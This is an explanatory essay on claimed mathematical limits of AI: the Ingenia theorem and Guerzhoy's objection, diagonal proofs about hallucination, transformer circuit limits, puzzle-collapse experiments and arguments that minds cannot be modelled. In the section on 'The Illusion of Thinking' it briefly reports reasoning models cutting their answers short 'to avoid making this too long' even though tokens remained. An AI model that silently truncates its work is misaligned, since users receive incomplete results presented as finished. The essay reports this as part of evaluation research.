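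To show that one problem is at least as hard as another, computer scientists use a reduction, which is a quick translation of one problem into the other. For example, the problem of coloring a map with three colors so that no two neighbors match can be translated into satisfiability. Each pairing of a country and a color becomes a yes-or-no choice, such as "France is red". The conditions are that France is red, green or blue, that France and Spain are not both red, and so on. Any fast method for satisfiability would then also color maps fast, so if map coloring is hard, satisfiability is too. Showing the reverse, that map coloring is hard if satisfiability is, requires a second translation, from satisfiability into map coloring.

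In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin proved that every problem in NP can be translated into satisfiability this way. A problem that every problem in NP can be translated into is called NP-hard, and a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for solving them all. According to *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024), researchers soon found that a wide range of other problems they already believed to be intractable were also NP-hard, which helped make NP-hardness the accepted sign of intractability.

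NP-hardness is a worst-case result, meaning that no fast method handles every case. Fast methods may still exist for most of the cases people care about. Computational Complexity's blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) argues that AI and other advances in computing already deliver most of the good things that P = NP would bring, while cryptographic codes remain unbroken. Those codes rely on more than worst-case hardness, because their designers need problems that are hard nearly every time. So *10 quick takes about AGI* goes too far in claiming that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI, though it is right that most of the results concern fully general solutions as problems grow without limit.

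### Would brains be stuck too?

The simplest argument from intractability is that intelligence requires solving NP-hard problems, which computers cannot do when the problems are large. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued along these lines in 2000 about the frame problem, roughly the problem of working out which beliefs an event leaves unchanged. The problem is intractable in general, but the Toronto computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy notes in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) that Fodor did not claim that people always solve it exactly.

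People surely don't solve such problems by trying every option. A brain has some 86 billion neurons, and if each performed a hundred useful steps a second, trying all 2¹⁰⁰ guest lists would take nearly five billion years. People use shortcuts and good guesses instead, and a computer can use those too. If the brain is a kind of computer, intractability limits it just as it limits a laptop.

Van Rooij and Guest's group avoid this objection by distinguishing between running a program and finding it. They allow that every program a brain runs may be fast, but claim that the engineer's search for such a program is intractable.

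### Dr. Ingenia's task

Their engineer is imaginary, and they call her Dr. Ingenia. She has a source of data, D, that supplies pairs consisting of a situation and something a human might do in it. The data contain no errors and no bias, and she can draw as many pairs as she has time for. She may use any machine learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. From the data she has to produce a program A, no longer than some limit K, that behaves roughly as humans do. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning, and count her as successful if, with probability at least δ(n), she gets a program for which

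Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

The terms are as follows:

- **s** is a situation drawn at random from D, written as a string of n zeros and ones, so n measures how complex situations can be.
- **A(s)** is what the program does in that situation.
- **B** is the set of all possible behaviors, and **Bₛ** is the set of those that a human might display in situation s.
- **|Bₛ|/|B|** is the share of behaviors that are human-like, which is how often a program would succeed by picking behaviors at random.
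- **ε(n)** is the margin by which the program has to beat random picking.
- **δ(n)** is the probability that her method produces such a program at all.

Both ε and δ may be tiny, as long as they are non-negligible, which means that for large n they stay above 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. Suppose there are eight possible behaviors, two of them human-like in any given situation, so that picking at random succeeds 25% of the time. With n = 1,000 and d = 2, 1/nᵈ is one in a million. Dr. Ingenia then succeeds if her program gets 25.0001% of situations right, even if her method produces such a program only once in a million tries.

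The task is this easy on purpose. If even the easy version is intractable, the argument goes, then the real one must be at least as hard, because its data is messy and scraped from the internet and its standards are much higher.

### The reduction from Perfect-vs-Chance

To prove that the task is intractable, they start from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which has nothing to do with people. A source supplies pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. There is a guarantee that one of two cases holds:

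- **Perfect:** some fast program of length at most k predicts y from x every time.
- **Chance:** no program of length at most k, however slow, predicts y noticeably better than a coin toss. (The permitted edge is 1/2 raised to the power n^(1−c), for a constant c between 0 and 1. With c = ½ and n = 10,000, that is about one in 10³⁰.)

The task is to distinguish perfect predictability from near-randomness. If the only way to recognize perfect predictability is to find the program, there are more than 10³⁰ candidates to try even for k = 100. Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that learning programs of this kind is NP-hard, settling a question open since about 1990.

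Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a method M solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each string x as a "situation" and each bit y as the "human behavior" in it, and set K equal to k. There are two possible behaviors and one is right, so random picking succeeds half the time.
3. Run M on these data many times. If it succeeds once in a million runs, ten million runs will almost certainly include a success.
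4. Test each resulting program on fresh pairs and keep the best one.
5. In the perfect case a good program exists, so M will have found one that beats a coin toss by a measurable margin. In the chance case no program of the permitted length can do so.
6. The test result therefore reveals which case holds, and all of these steps together take polynomial time. But Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, so M does not exist.

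They call the result the Ingenia theorem. Hirahara's reduction uses randomness, so the argument requires a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, namely that fast programs with access to random numbers can't solve every problem in NP either. Few computer scientists would object to that assumption. More data would not help Dr. Ingenia, because results of this type concern the running time a learner needs, however many examples it has, as *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) explains.

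The paper concludes from the theorem that AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, or even like one coherent part of it, such as language or perception. It argues that building the parts separately won't work either, because an efficient way to build and join them would be an efficient way to build the whole. It calls existing systems "decoys" that must go wrong in exponentially many situations, and says that people who take them for models of the mind end up with an impoverished picture of themselves.

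"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" addresses chatbots that seem human-like by arguing that anyone who finds an AI very human-like is not testing it critically enough. It cites systems that looked human-like until researchers tested them harder. Such failures are real, but any success can also be attributed to a weak test. This makes the theorem's application to actual AI nearly impossible to refute by observation, so the case has to rest on the proof.

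### Guerzhoy's objection

In the description of Dr. Ingenia's task, D is the distribution of human behavior, but in step 2 of the reduction, D comes from the instance of Perfect-vs-Chance and may be any distribution that a computer can sample from in polynomial time. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identified this switch as the flaw in the proof.

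A method that learns human behavior well might still learn nothing from the data in step 2. It would then be no use for solving Perfect-vs-Chance, and there would be no contradiction. The proof reaches a contradiction only if M works on every distribution, and the paper's appendix does require M to learn "regardless of the distribution". With that requirement, the proof can succeed, but AI-by-Learning becomes the problem of learning any pattern that a fast program could produce. Computer scientists have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984 that no fast method can do that, and the result is not specific to people.

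Human behavior is one distribution, and it has a lot of structure. Chess players follow the rules of chess, and speakers mostly follow the grammar of their language. The images people see are structured too, with edges that form shapes and shapes that form objects.

Guerzhoy shows what goes wrong by applying the proof to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that researchers use to test image recognition. The photographs replace the situations, and labels such as "dog" replace the behaviors. Every step of the proof works as it did before, because none depends on what the strings stand for. The conclusion would be that no computer can feasibly learn to classify ImageNet, but a neural network learned to do so in 2012.

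Guerzhoy also considers the task of telling bright images from dark ones, according to whether their average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The rule is simple to program, and a learner needs only a few examples to find it, yet the proof would imply that it can't be learned. A defender of the proof could say that ImageNet really is intractable and that the engineers were lucky, but couldn't say the same of this task.

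He compares the mistake to calling a particular satisfiability problem hard because satisfiability is NP-hard in general. There is still a fast method for problems in which every condition involves only two choices. Suppose a planner is drawing up a guest list, and one condition is "invite Ann or Bob." If Ann is out, Bob must be in, and another condition may then rule out Carla. A program can follow these chains and check whether, for any guest, inviting them would mean leaving them out and leaving them out would mean inviting them. If this happens for no guest, a suitable list exists.

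The low standard for success makes the gap between the theorem and human behavior even clearer. In typed conversation, for example, B contains every string of a certain length. Nearly all of these are gibberish, so random typing almost never produces something a person might say. A program that answers every remark with "I'm not sure" does far better than random typing, because people do say this in a great many situations. It therefore meets the formal condition for success on real human conversation without learning anything. A higher standard would exclude such programs, but the hardness in the proof would still come from distributions that may look nothing like human behavior.

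This also undermines the argument that the real task must be harder than Dr. Ingenia's. She has perfect data and an easy target, but her method must also work on every distribution a computer can sample, which no real engineer needs. As Guerzhoy says, her problem is easier in some respects, but the paper doesn't rule out that it is harder in others.

*Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the proof, published Guerzhoy's critique in 2026. Van Rooij and Guest restated their conclusion that June in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), writing that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI. They cite the 2024 theorem as having shown this and do not address Guerzhoy's objection in the main text. Solomon Shalom Lijo, who is also skeptical of AGI, writes in a 2026 preprint that the argument "proves too much". He bases his own case instead on energy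 requirements and the need for a body, among other things, and claims only that current methods won't produce AGI within a few years.

### Inductive bias and the no-free-lunch theorems

No method can learn everything, because a learner has to go beyond its examples, and the examples alone never determine how. Suppose there are eight possible situations, each represented by a string of three bits and labeled yes or no. A learner sees the labels of seven strings and must guess the eighth. Exactly two rules fit what it has seen, one that labels the last string yes and one that labels it no. Averaged over all 256 possible rules, every learner therefore guesses correctly half the time.

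This is a small case of the no-free-lunch theorems, under which all learners do equally well on unseen examples, averaged over every possible rule. Most of those rules are patternless, like a list of coin tosses, and nobody needs to learn them. Grigoryan (2026), in *Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization*, calls it a common misreading to conclude from "no algorithm is universally best" that "no better algorithm exists for my problem".

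Learners succeed by favoring some rules over others before they see any data, a preference called inductive bias. The network that learned ImageNet was convolutional, which means it applies the same small pattern detectors across the whole image. In a photograph of 200 by 200 pixels, a unit connected to every pixel has 40,000 adjustable numbers, while a convolutional unit that scans three-by-three patches has nine, reused at every position. This builds in the assumption that an edge in one corner is the same kind of thing as an edge in another. The assumption is true of photographs but would be useless for data without that structure.

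The right bias can even make an apparently hopeless problem easy. In the subset parity problem, each string of bits is labelled by whether it has an odd number of ones in a secret set of positions. *the subset parity learning problem much more than you wanted* explains that if the strings are long, a neural network trained in the usual way, by many small adjustments, has effectively no chance of reaching even 51% accuracy. But a program that assumes from the start that the labels follow this kind of rule can treat each example as an equation and find the secret set by ordinary algebra, using not many more examples than there are bits in each string.

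Whether AI-by-Learning is feasible for human behavior depends on whether engineers can find a bias that suits that behavior. The Ingenia theorem can't show whether they can, because it concerns methods that must work for every distribution.

### What a repaired proof would need

Guerzhoy thinks someone could conceivably prove a theorem about real human behavior, but sees serious obstacles. The proof would need an exact definition of "human-like", since a mathematical reduction requires a mathematical description of D, which nobody has. It would also have to show that human behavior is complicated in a way that defeats learning whatever the learner's inductive bias, not just that it is very complicated.

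A skeptic could look for the hardness in some particular human behavior. People can follow algorithms, including ones whose output looks random to anyone who doesn't know the procedure. For example, a person with a pencil can encrypt a message with a one-time pad, a secret random key that the sender uses once and throws away. No learner could predict the result without the key.

But no human could either, so failing at this doesn't make a machine less intelligent than a person. Guerzhoy adds that people need pen and paper for any long calculation, and that learning may be much easier if the data include the intermediate steps. If the data also include a computer program for the algorithm, the difficulty probably disappears. A repaired proof would have to show that something people do, and that matters to intelligence, remains unlearnable even when the learner can see how they do it.

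Prediction may also be the wrong standard. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word rather than predicting a single one. Computational Complexity's *Machine Learning and Complexity* (2026) describes an attempt to analyze such models as probability distributions that a computer can calculate quickly. On this approach, a model can treat whatever it can't compute as random. For example, it might be unable to predict which password a person will choose but still produce one that a person could have chosen. The Ingenia condition requires only this, since any behavior in Bₛ counts.

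None of this shows that human-like AI is learnable. Guerzhoy says explicitly that he has not proved the opposite of van Rooij and colleagues' claim, and that the structure of human behavior might turn out to be intractable to learn. He also allows that a good inductive bias might exist and never be found. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that there is no proof that AGI is inevitable. They go further and say that anyone who calls it inevitable must first prove that a tractable method exists. That is a fair demand of people who mean "inevitable" literally, but someone who expects AGI because machines keep improving is making a forecast, which doesn't need that kind of proof.

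### How humans came to exist

People are evidence about how hard it is to produce a mind. Evolution produced brains without an engineer, and each child learns to behave like the people around it from a limited number of examples. The child starts with a strong inductive bias, which comes partly from a genome that would fit in less than a gigabyte of memory. Van Rooij and colleagues allow that brains may run only fast programs, but they do not explain how such programs arose or how children acquire them. They say that nobody yet knows how to reproduce capacities such as reasoning or language computationally, and that explaining minds is as impossible to automate as creating them.

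Guerzhoy turns this into a dilemma for skeptics who believe that ordinary physical processes produced humans. If producing human-level minds is intractable assuming P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or our existence is an exponentially unlikely accident. Such an accident might happen somewhere in a large enough universe, and only the planet where it happened would have observers. Guerzhoy would sooner doubt that P ≠ NP than accept such an accident.

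But skeptics have a better reply, which is that Dr. Ingenia has to match an existing target, human behavior, while evolution had no target. Evolution produced some intelligent animal, and whatever that animal did became human behavior. Producing some kind of intelligence could be feasible even if reproducing a particular one were not.

This preserves the claim that human-like AI is intractable, but makes it irrelevant to AGI in the ordinary sense, which is about what a machine can do. A machine that does the work of a chemist or a lawyer needs to get the right answers, whether or not it gets them as a person would. It also doesn't have to learn only from human examples. The best chess programs improved by playing against themselves, and they choose moves that no grandmaster would.

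## Impossibility results about language models

Other impossibility results concern the systems behind today's chatbots. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that pass the text through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every position draw on information from earlier positions. The last layer gives a probability for each possible next token. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

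A language model's computation per token depends on the length of the text but not on the difficulty of the question. In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) found that a small Llama model performed 109,243,372,873 arithmetic operations on each 17-token prompt they tested, whether the prompt was about renewable energy or an equation.

A proof that a language model cannot do something may apply to transformers alone, to transformers plus any software attached to them, or to everything that computes. Engineers can get around a limit on transformers alone by adding a calculator or changing the design. A limit on all computation has no such workaround, but it also applies to people if brains compute.

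### Why no model can be right about everything

A language model hallucinates when it makes something up and presents it as fact. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves that no training can eliminate this completely. The paper assumes that every possible input has exactly one correct output, and it counts a model as hallucinating if the model still gets at least one input wrong however long it trains.

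Their proof resembles the one for the halting problem. List all the models, counting each stage of a model's training as a separate model, and list all the possible inputs. Then go down the diagonal of the table and define each correct answer to be different from the one found there:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
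| Model 3 | no | yes | **no** |
| Correct answer | no | no | yes |

Given a list of models, one can define a task in which the correct answer to input 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to input 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model on the list is then wrong about at least one input. This only requires that a program can generate the list, which is true for all existing models. If answers can be longer than "yes" or "no", one can also make the correct answer to input 100 differ from the answers of all the first 100 models. Model 3 is then wrong about input 3 and every input after it.

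Xu and colleagues conclude that real models must hallucinate too, but their proof doesn't establish this, because it defines the correct answers based on the models' outputs. In the real world, whether a shark is a mammal does not depend on what any model outputs.

The correct answers to the halting problem are fixed in advance. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) shows that any model that always answers "halts" or "runs forever" is wrong about infinitely many programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, someone could put the corrections in a table and combine the table with the model to solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

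A model can hallucinate on infinitely many inputs and still hallucinate very rarely. There are infinitely many powers of ten, but only seven among the first million whole numbers. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki et al., 2025) shows that enough good training data can make the probability of a hallucination negligible, even though infinitely many inputs still cause one. The diagonal proof doesn't show how often a model errs, or whether it errs on any question anyone would ask.

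A model could also avoid false statements by saying "I don't know" whenever it was unsure, though this would leave some questions unanswered. Xu and colleagues grant that a model that never answers never hallucinates. Landymore's *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds* reports that OpenAI researchers reject the word "inevitable" for hallucinations because a model can decline to answer, though they accept that accuracy will never reach 100%.

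Other results are more informative about actual error rates. Kalai and Vempala proved that a calibrated model, roughly one whose probabilities match real frequencies, must hallucinate at a rate at least equal to the share of facts that appeared exactly once in its training data. Karpowicz (2025) describes their result in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* and adds one of his own. He argues that when parts of a model compete over the same fact, the model cannot combine their contents without giving up something desirable, such as truthfulness or justified confidence. He says this is not "a proof that every model or every query must fail". Models may be hallucinating less than they used to, but Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) warns that the remaining errors are harder to catch because they sound convincing.

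The diagonal proof uses no facts about neural networks, so it applies to any reasoner whose answers a program could compute. If human thought is computable, that includes every human. A skeptic who thinks people are exempt needs a separate argument that human thought is not computable. Lucas and Penrose tried to provide one, but even if they were right, people would still make many mistakes.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

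The limits on a transformer that has to answer immediately are much tighter. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys them by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, and a majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of them are. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from input to output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve with a depth that doesn't depend on the input's length and a number of gates that grows only polynomially with it.

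Each layer of a transformer computes weighted averages, which a fixed-depth circuit can compute. The number of layers is also fixed, so the whole forward pass stays within TC⁰, given realistic limits on numerical precision. Widening the network does not remove this limit. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) explains that even a very wide transformer of fixed depth performs only a constant number of attention operations.

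Given five cups in a row and a list of shuffles, anyone can work out where each cup ends up by doing the shuffles in order. But Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, note that this type of problem is widely believed to lie outside TC⁰. If so, no transformer can solve it in one pass for lists of every length. Nobody has proved that it lies outside TC⁰, and as of August 2026 it was still unknown whether TC⁰ contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

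The difficulty disappears if the model may write down the position of the cups after each shuffle. Each pass then has to do only one shuffle, starting from the arrangement that the model has just written. This use of intermediate text is called chain of thought. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much different amounts of it add:

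| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | little or nothing more |
| About n | track a system with finitely many states, such as the cups |
| Polynomial in n | exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | anything a Turing machine can do |

The last row comes from other results in Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey. To imitate a Turing machine, the transformer records at each step what the machine writes and which way its head moves. The transformer has no tape, so to find the symbol now under the head, it adds up all the moves so far to get the head's position, then looks up what the machine wrote the last time the head was there.

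With enough room to write, a transformer is a universal computer. This means that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) distinguishes what the architecture can represent from what finite models achieve, and concludes that practical transformers fall far short of the theoretical limit. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that a polynomial number of passes through a large model probably takes too much computation to be practical.

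### The Sikkas' argument about costly tasks

Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, and his son Varin claim a much lower limit. For a text of N tokens, with d numbers representing each token, a model performs about N² × d operations in one pass. They reason that it cannot correctly do a task that requires more steps than this, except by accident. They state as a theorem that a model will "unavoidably hallucinate" if its prompt contains a task that takes n³ steps or more, where n is less than N. Their examples include multiplying matrices and checking that a route through 20 cities is the shortest, which they say means comparing it with about 10¹⁷ others.

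But N² × d is the computation needed for one token, and an answer may contain thousands of tokens. Another of the paper's examples is listing every string of a given length. There are 1,024 strings of ten bits, so a model that lists them makes at least 1,024 passes, and the work grows with the list. Merrill and Sabharwal's result also directly contradicts the theorem, because a transformer that writes out enough steps can solve any polynomial-time problem, including matrix multiplication.

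The number of operations is a poor guide even to what a single pass can do. With N = 1,000 and d = 3,000, a pass takes three billion operations, while n³ is below one billion for every n less than N. Tracking the cups through a thousand shuffles takes only a thousand steps, but a single pass probably can't do this sort of task in general, because it can do only a few of its operations in sequence.

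The Sikkas doubt that reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, escape the limit. They argue first that each token still takes the same amount of computation. This is true, but a long computation can consist of easy steps. They also argue that many tasks would need more tokens than anyone allows, which is a real constraint. In *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), most of the problems analyzed need a number of reasoning tokens at least proportional to the length of the input. Proportional growth is manageable. Exponential growth is not, but ordinary programs and people can't manage it either. The 20-city problem is also a poor example of exponential growth, because a standard exact method solves it in roughly 400 million steps. The Sikkas get 10¹⁷ only by ruling out every shortcut.

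### "The Illusion of Thinking"

The Sikkas also cite an experiment from Apple. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise gradually without changing the rules. A simulator checked every move. The best known puzzle is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third as a spare. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one.

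To move ten disks, the player moves the top nine to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the nine on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks need 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten disks.

Apple's researchers gave each model 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on puzzles of medium difficulty, but beyond some size the accuracy of both fell to nearly zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning turned on, was almost perfect with five disks and began to fail with eight. As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models wrote less reasoning, even though they had tokens left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help, although the models then only had to carry it out.

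Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, objected that the experiment tested typing more than reasoning. At about ten tokens per move, the answers soon become very long:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |

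A solution for thirteen disks would not fit in 64,000 tokens, but the models failed long before reaching that limit. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that they stopped early to keep their answers short, as in one output that contained the phrase "to avoid making this too long". This may explain some of the failures, but it doesn't explain why Claude's first error with 12 disks came within the first 50 moves, when it had made more than 100 correct moves with ten. When *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the test with up to eight disks, no answer was cut off.

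Length also matters because small errors accumulate. A model that gets each token right 99.99% of the time has only about a 37% chance of writing 10,000 tokens without a mistake. A model that has learned the method can therefore still score low on a long puzzle, though the low score does show that it cannot carry out the method reliably.

Lawsen's other criticism is decisive for one of the puzzles, River Crossing, in which pairs of people have to cross a river under restrictions on who may be left with whom. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, but the models still got zero for not solving it. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same criticism. The criticism does not apply to Claude's failure with three pairs, because that version can be solved in 11 moves.

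*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested later models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles, and again reports a sharp collapse in performance once a puzzle requires too many steps. Newer models have since surpassed those two.

### Models with tools

Lawsen also asked several of the 2025 models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. In a small number of trials, they nearly always used fewer than 5,000 tokens to write a correct program, which prints all 32,767 moves. The program appears in many textbooks, so writing it is weak evidence of reasoning, but it does solve the puzzle.

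A model can even solve a very long puzzle without writing such a program. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. An error rate of one in a thousand moves would have made success practically impossible. The system had separate copies of a language model vote on each move, so an occasional error by one copy did no harm. The collapse that Apple found is therefore a limit on a model producing one long answer by itself, and engineers can design systems that avoid it.

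External memory also helps, though not perfectly. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) trained small models on puzzles with up to eight disks and then tested them on puzzles with 12. At least 99.75% of the tokens were correct, but whether the whole solution was correct varied between training runs. A system with tools still needs some way to catch errors, such as the proof-checking language Lean in mathematics.

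Vishal Sikka accepts much of this. According to Landymore, Sikka told *Wired* that his paper is about a "pure" language model and that "you can build components around LLMs that overcome those limitations". His argument is therefore not an objection to AGI, which may include components other than a language model.

Adding a component to a language model does not remove a limit on all computation. Xu and colleagues say that their theorem does not apply to a model with outside knowledge or tools, because such a model gets information about the correct answers from outside its training examples. That is right if the tool contains the correct answers, as a database might. But a model combined with a code interpreter is still a computable system, so the diagonal proof applies to it. The proof would apply equally to a mathematician with a laptop, unless something in the mathematician's thinking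 is uncomputable.

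## Complex systems and the claim that minds cannot be modeled

Undecidability and intractability limit what a computer can do with a problem that someone has already stated exactly. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith think the trouble starts earlier. A computer can only run mathematical models, they say, and nobody can write the model that AGI would need. Slightly simplified, Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue as follows:

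1. AGI requires technology with an intelligence at least comparable to a human's.
2. The only way to engineer this is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system's behavior, one needs a mathematical model that predicts it.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The brain and nervous system are a complex system.
6. So AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith mean "not ever", and they extend the claim to animals as clever as crows. Their core argument is the same in the revised and expanded second edition (Landgrebe and Smith 2025). In October 2026 they defended it against the main objections in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith 2026). They accept that the brain is entirely physical, so their argument depends on whether mathematics can model physical systems of this kind.

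### What makes a system complex

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behavior explicit equations can capture. *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (Simon 2024) summarizes the seven features of complex systems listed in their book. A complex system gains and loses parts over time. Its parts play different roles, and all four basic forces of physics act on them at once. Energy from outside keeps the system from settling into equilibrium, and its border with its surroundings keeps shifting. It is also chaotic and "non-ergodic" (explained below). Living things have all seven features.

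Chaos is the best understood of these. A chaotic system may follow exact rules, but any small error in measuring its present state grows exponentially. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, gives a formula for how far ahead a forecast can reach:

T = (1/λ) × log(δ/(Cε)).

Here ε is the error in the starting measurement, δ is the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, λ is the rate at which errors grow, and C is a constant. Suppose errors grow tenfold every three days. Measuring ten times more accurately then extends the forecast by three days, and extending it by 30 days requires measurements ten billion times more accurate.

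This limits forecasts of a particular system, but it doesn't stop anyone from simulating that kind of system. Nobody can say far in advance which houses a hurricane will hit, but as Simon points out, a model can generate hurricanes that behave like real ones. Forecasts can also be good enough without being exact. No general exact formula describes how three or more bodies move under gravity, but NASA still hit and diverted an asteroid 160 meters wide, seven million miles away.

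### Ergodicity

The 2026 paper rests most of its formal case on non-ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. For example, the average is about 3.5 whether one die is rolled a million times or a million dice are rolled once.

Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of two-headed and two-tailed coins. Across the bag, half of all tosses come up heads. But anyone who draws one coin and keeps tossing it will get only heads or only tails, so the process is non-ergodic. Formally, a system is ergodic if every set of states that it never enters or leaves has probability 0 or 1. The two-headed coins form such a set, with probability ½.

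Landgrebe and Smith borrow a less obvious example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chances. For players who start with $100, there are four equally likely results after two rounds:

| Rounds | Wealth |
|---|---|
| win, win | $225 |
| win, lose | $90 |
| lose, win | $90 |
| lose, lose | $36 |

The average is $110.25, a gain of 5% a round, but three players in four have lost money. In the long run, a typical player wins about half the rounds. A win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so this player loses about 5% a round (the square root of 0.9 is about 0.949). After 100 rounds, the average is roughly $13,000, while the typical player has 52 cents. A few very lucky players account for the difference.

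This process is non-ergodic, but a few lines of code can simulate it by repeatedly multiplying a number by 1.5 or 0.6, chosen at random each time. Non-ergodicity alone therefore doesn't make a process impossible to model.

Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this objection and answer that the example "does not generalise to real complex systems", because those lack the recurrent patterns that a model needs. The gamble is indeed unusually simple, with one known rule that never changes. But if a non-ergodic process with a known rule is easy to model, then the obstacle is the lack of a rule that anyone can find, not non-ergodicity itself, and the mathematics of ergodicity doesn't show that brains lack such a rule. Human behavior also has many recurrent patterns, and Landgrebe and Smith themselves grant that language models have captured most of the patterns of correct syntax.

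### When the world differs from the training data

They connect ergodicity to machine learning through the way a learner trains. It adjusts itself to make its average error on n examples small:

R̂ = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f(xᵢ) is its answer to example i, yᵢ is the right answer, and ℓ measures how far apart they are. The theory guarantees a similarly small error on new cases only if those cases come from the same distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith say that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so the cases a machine meets in use will always come from a different distribution.

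A change of distribution and non-ergodicity can each occur without the other. If a learner trains on a fair die and then encounters a loaded one, the distribution has changed, although each die is ergodic. Peters's gamble is non-ergodic, but a learner that trains on a thousand players of it and then encounters a thousand others faces the same distribution.

Non-ergodicity can *cause* a change of distribution when the training data come from a single history. A learner that has seen tosses of only one coin, which has two heads, will expect heads from every coin in the bag. The worry is reasonable because the real world provides only one history to learn from.

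Still, the argument doesn't need both ideas. A change of distribution removes the guarantee whatever caused it, and no theorem about ergodicity is needed to see that the world keeps changing. The argument also lacks a step from "no guarantee" to "impossible". In Peters's gamble, players soon hold sums that nobody in the training data held, but a learner that has picked up the two multipliers will still predict the next round as well as anyone can. People, who have no guarantee either, manage in new situations in much the same way, by relying on whatever has stayed the same.

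Landgrebe and Smith also make a testable prediction, that machines will fail on sequences of tokens absent from their training material. Their paper is dated October 9, 2026, three days after OpenAI released its AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Nobody had found a proof before, so none was in the training material. Landgrebe and Smith distrust benchmark scores because test questions leak into training data, but a leak cannot explain a new proof. Taken literally, the prediction is false. A weaker version could still be true, since mathematics, unlike running a kindergarten, has fixed rules and answers that a computer can check.

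### Simulating a brain from physics

One reply to Landgrebe and Smith starts from physics and the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, the claim that a universal computer can simulate every finite physical system. They set it out in three steps:

1. The brain is a finite physical system.
2. It changes according to physical laws. In quantum mechanics, if H describes the energy of an isolated system, the operator U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ) turns its present state into its state a time t later. (ħ is a constant of nature.)
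3. By the principle, a universal quantum computer can simulate this change as accurately as one likes. So nothing in principle prevents the simulation of a brain.

Landgrebe and Smith correctly object that the principle is a conjecture. Their more interesting objection is that the simulation is useless without H and the starting state. A brain contains roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings. Nobody can measure all of this. Storing even one bit per particle would take about 12 trillion one-terabyte drives.

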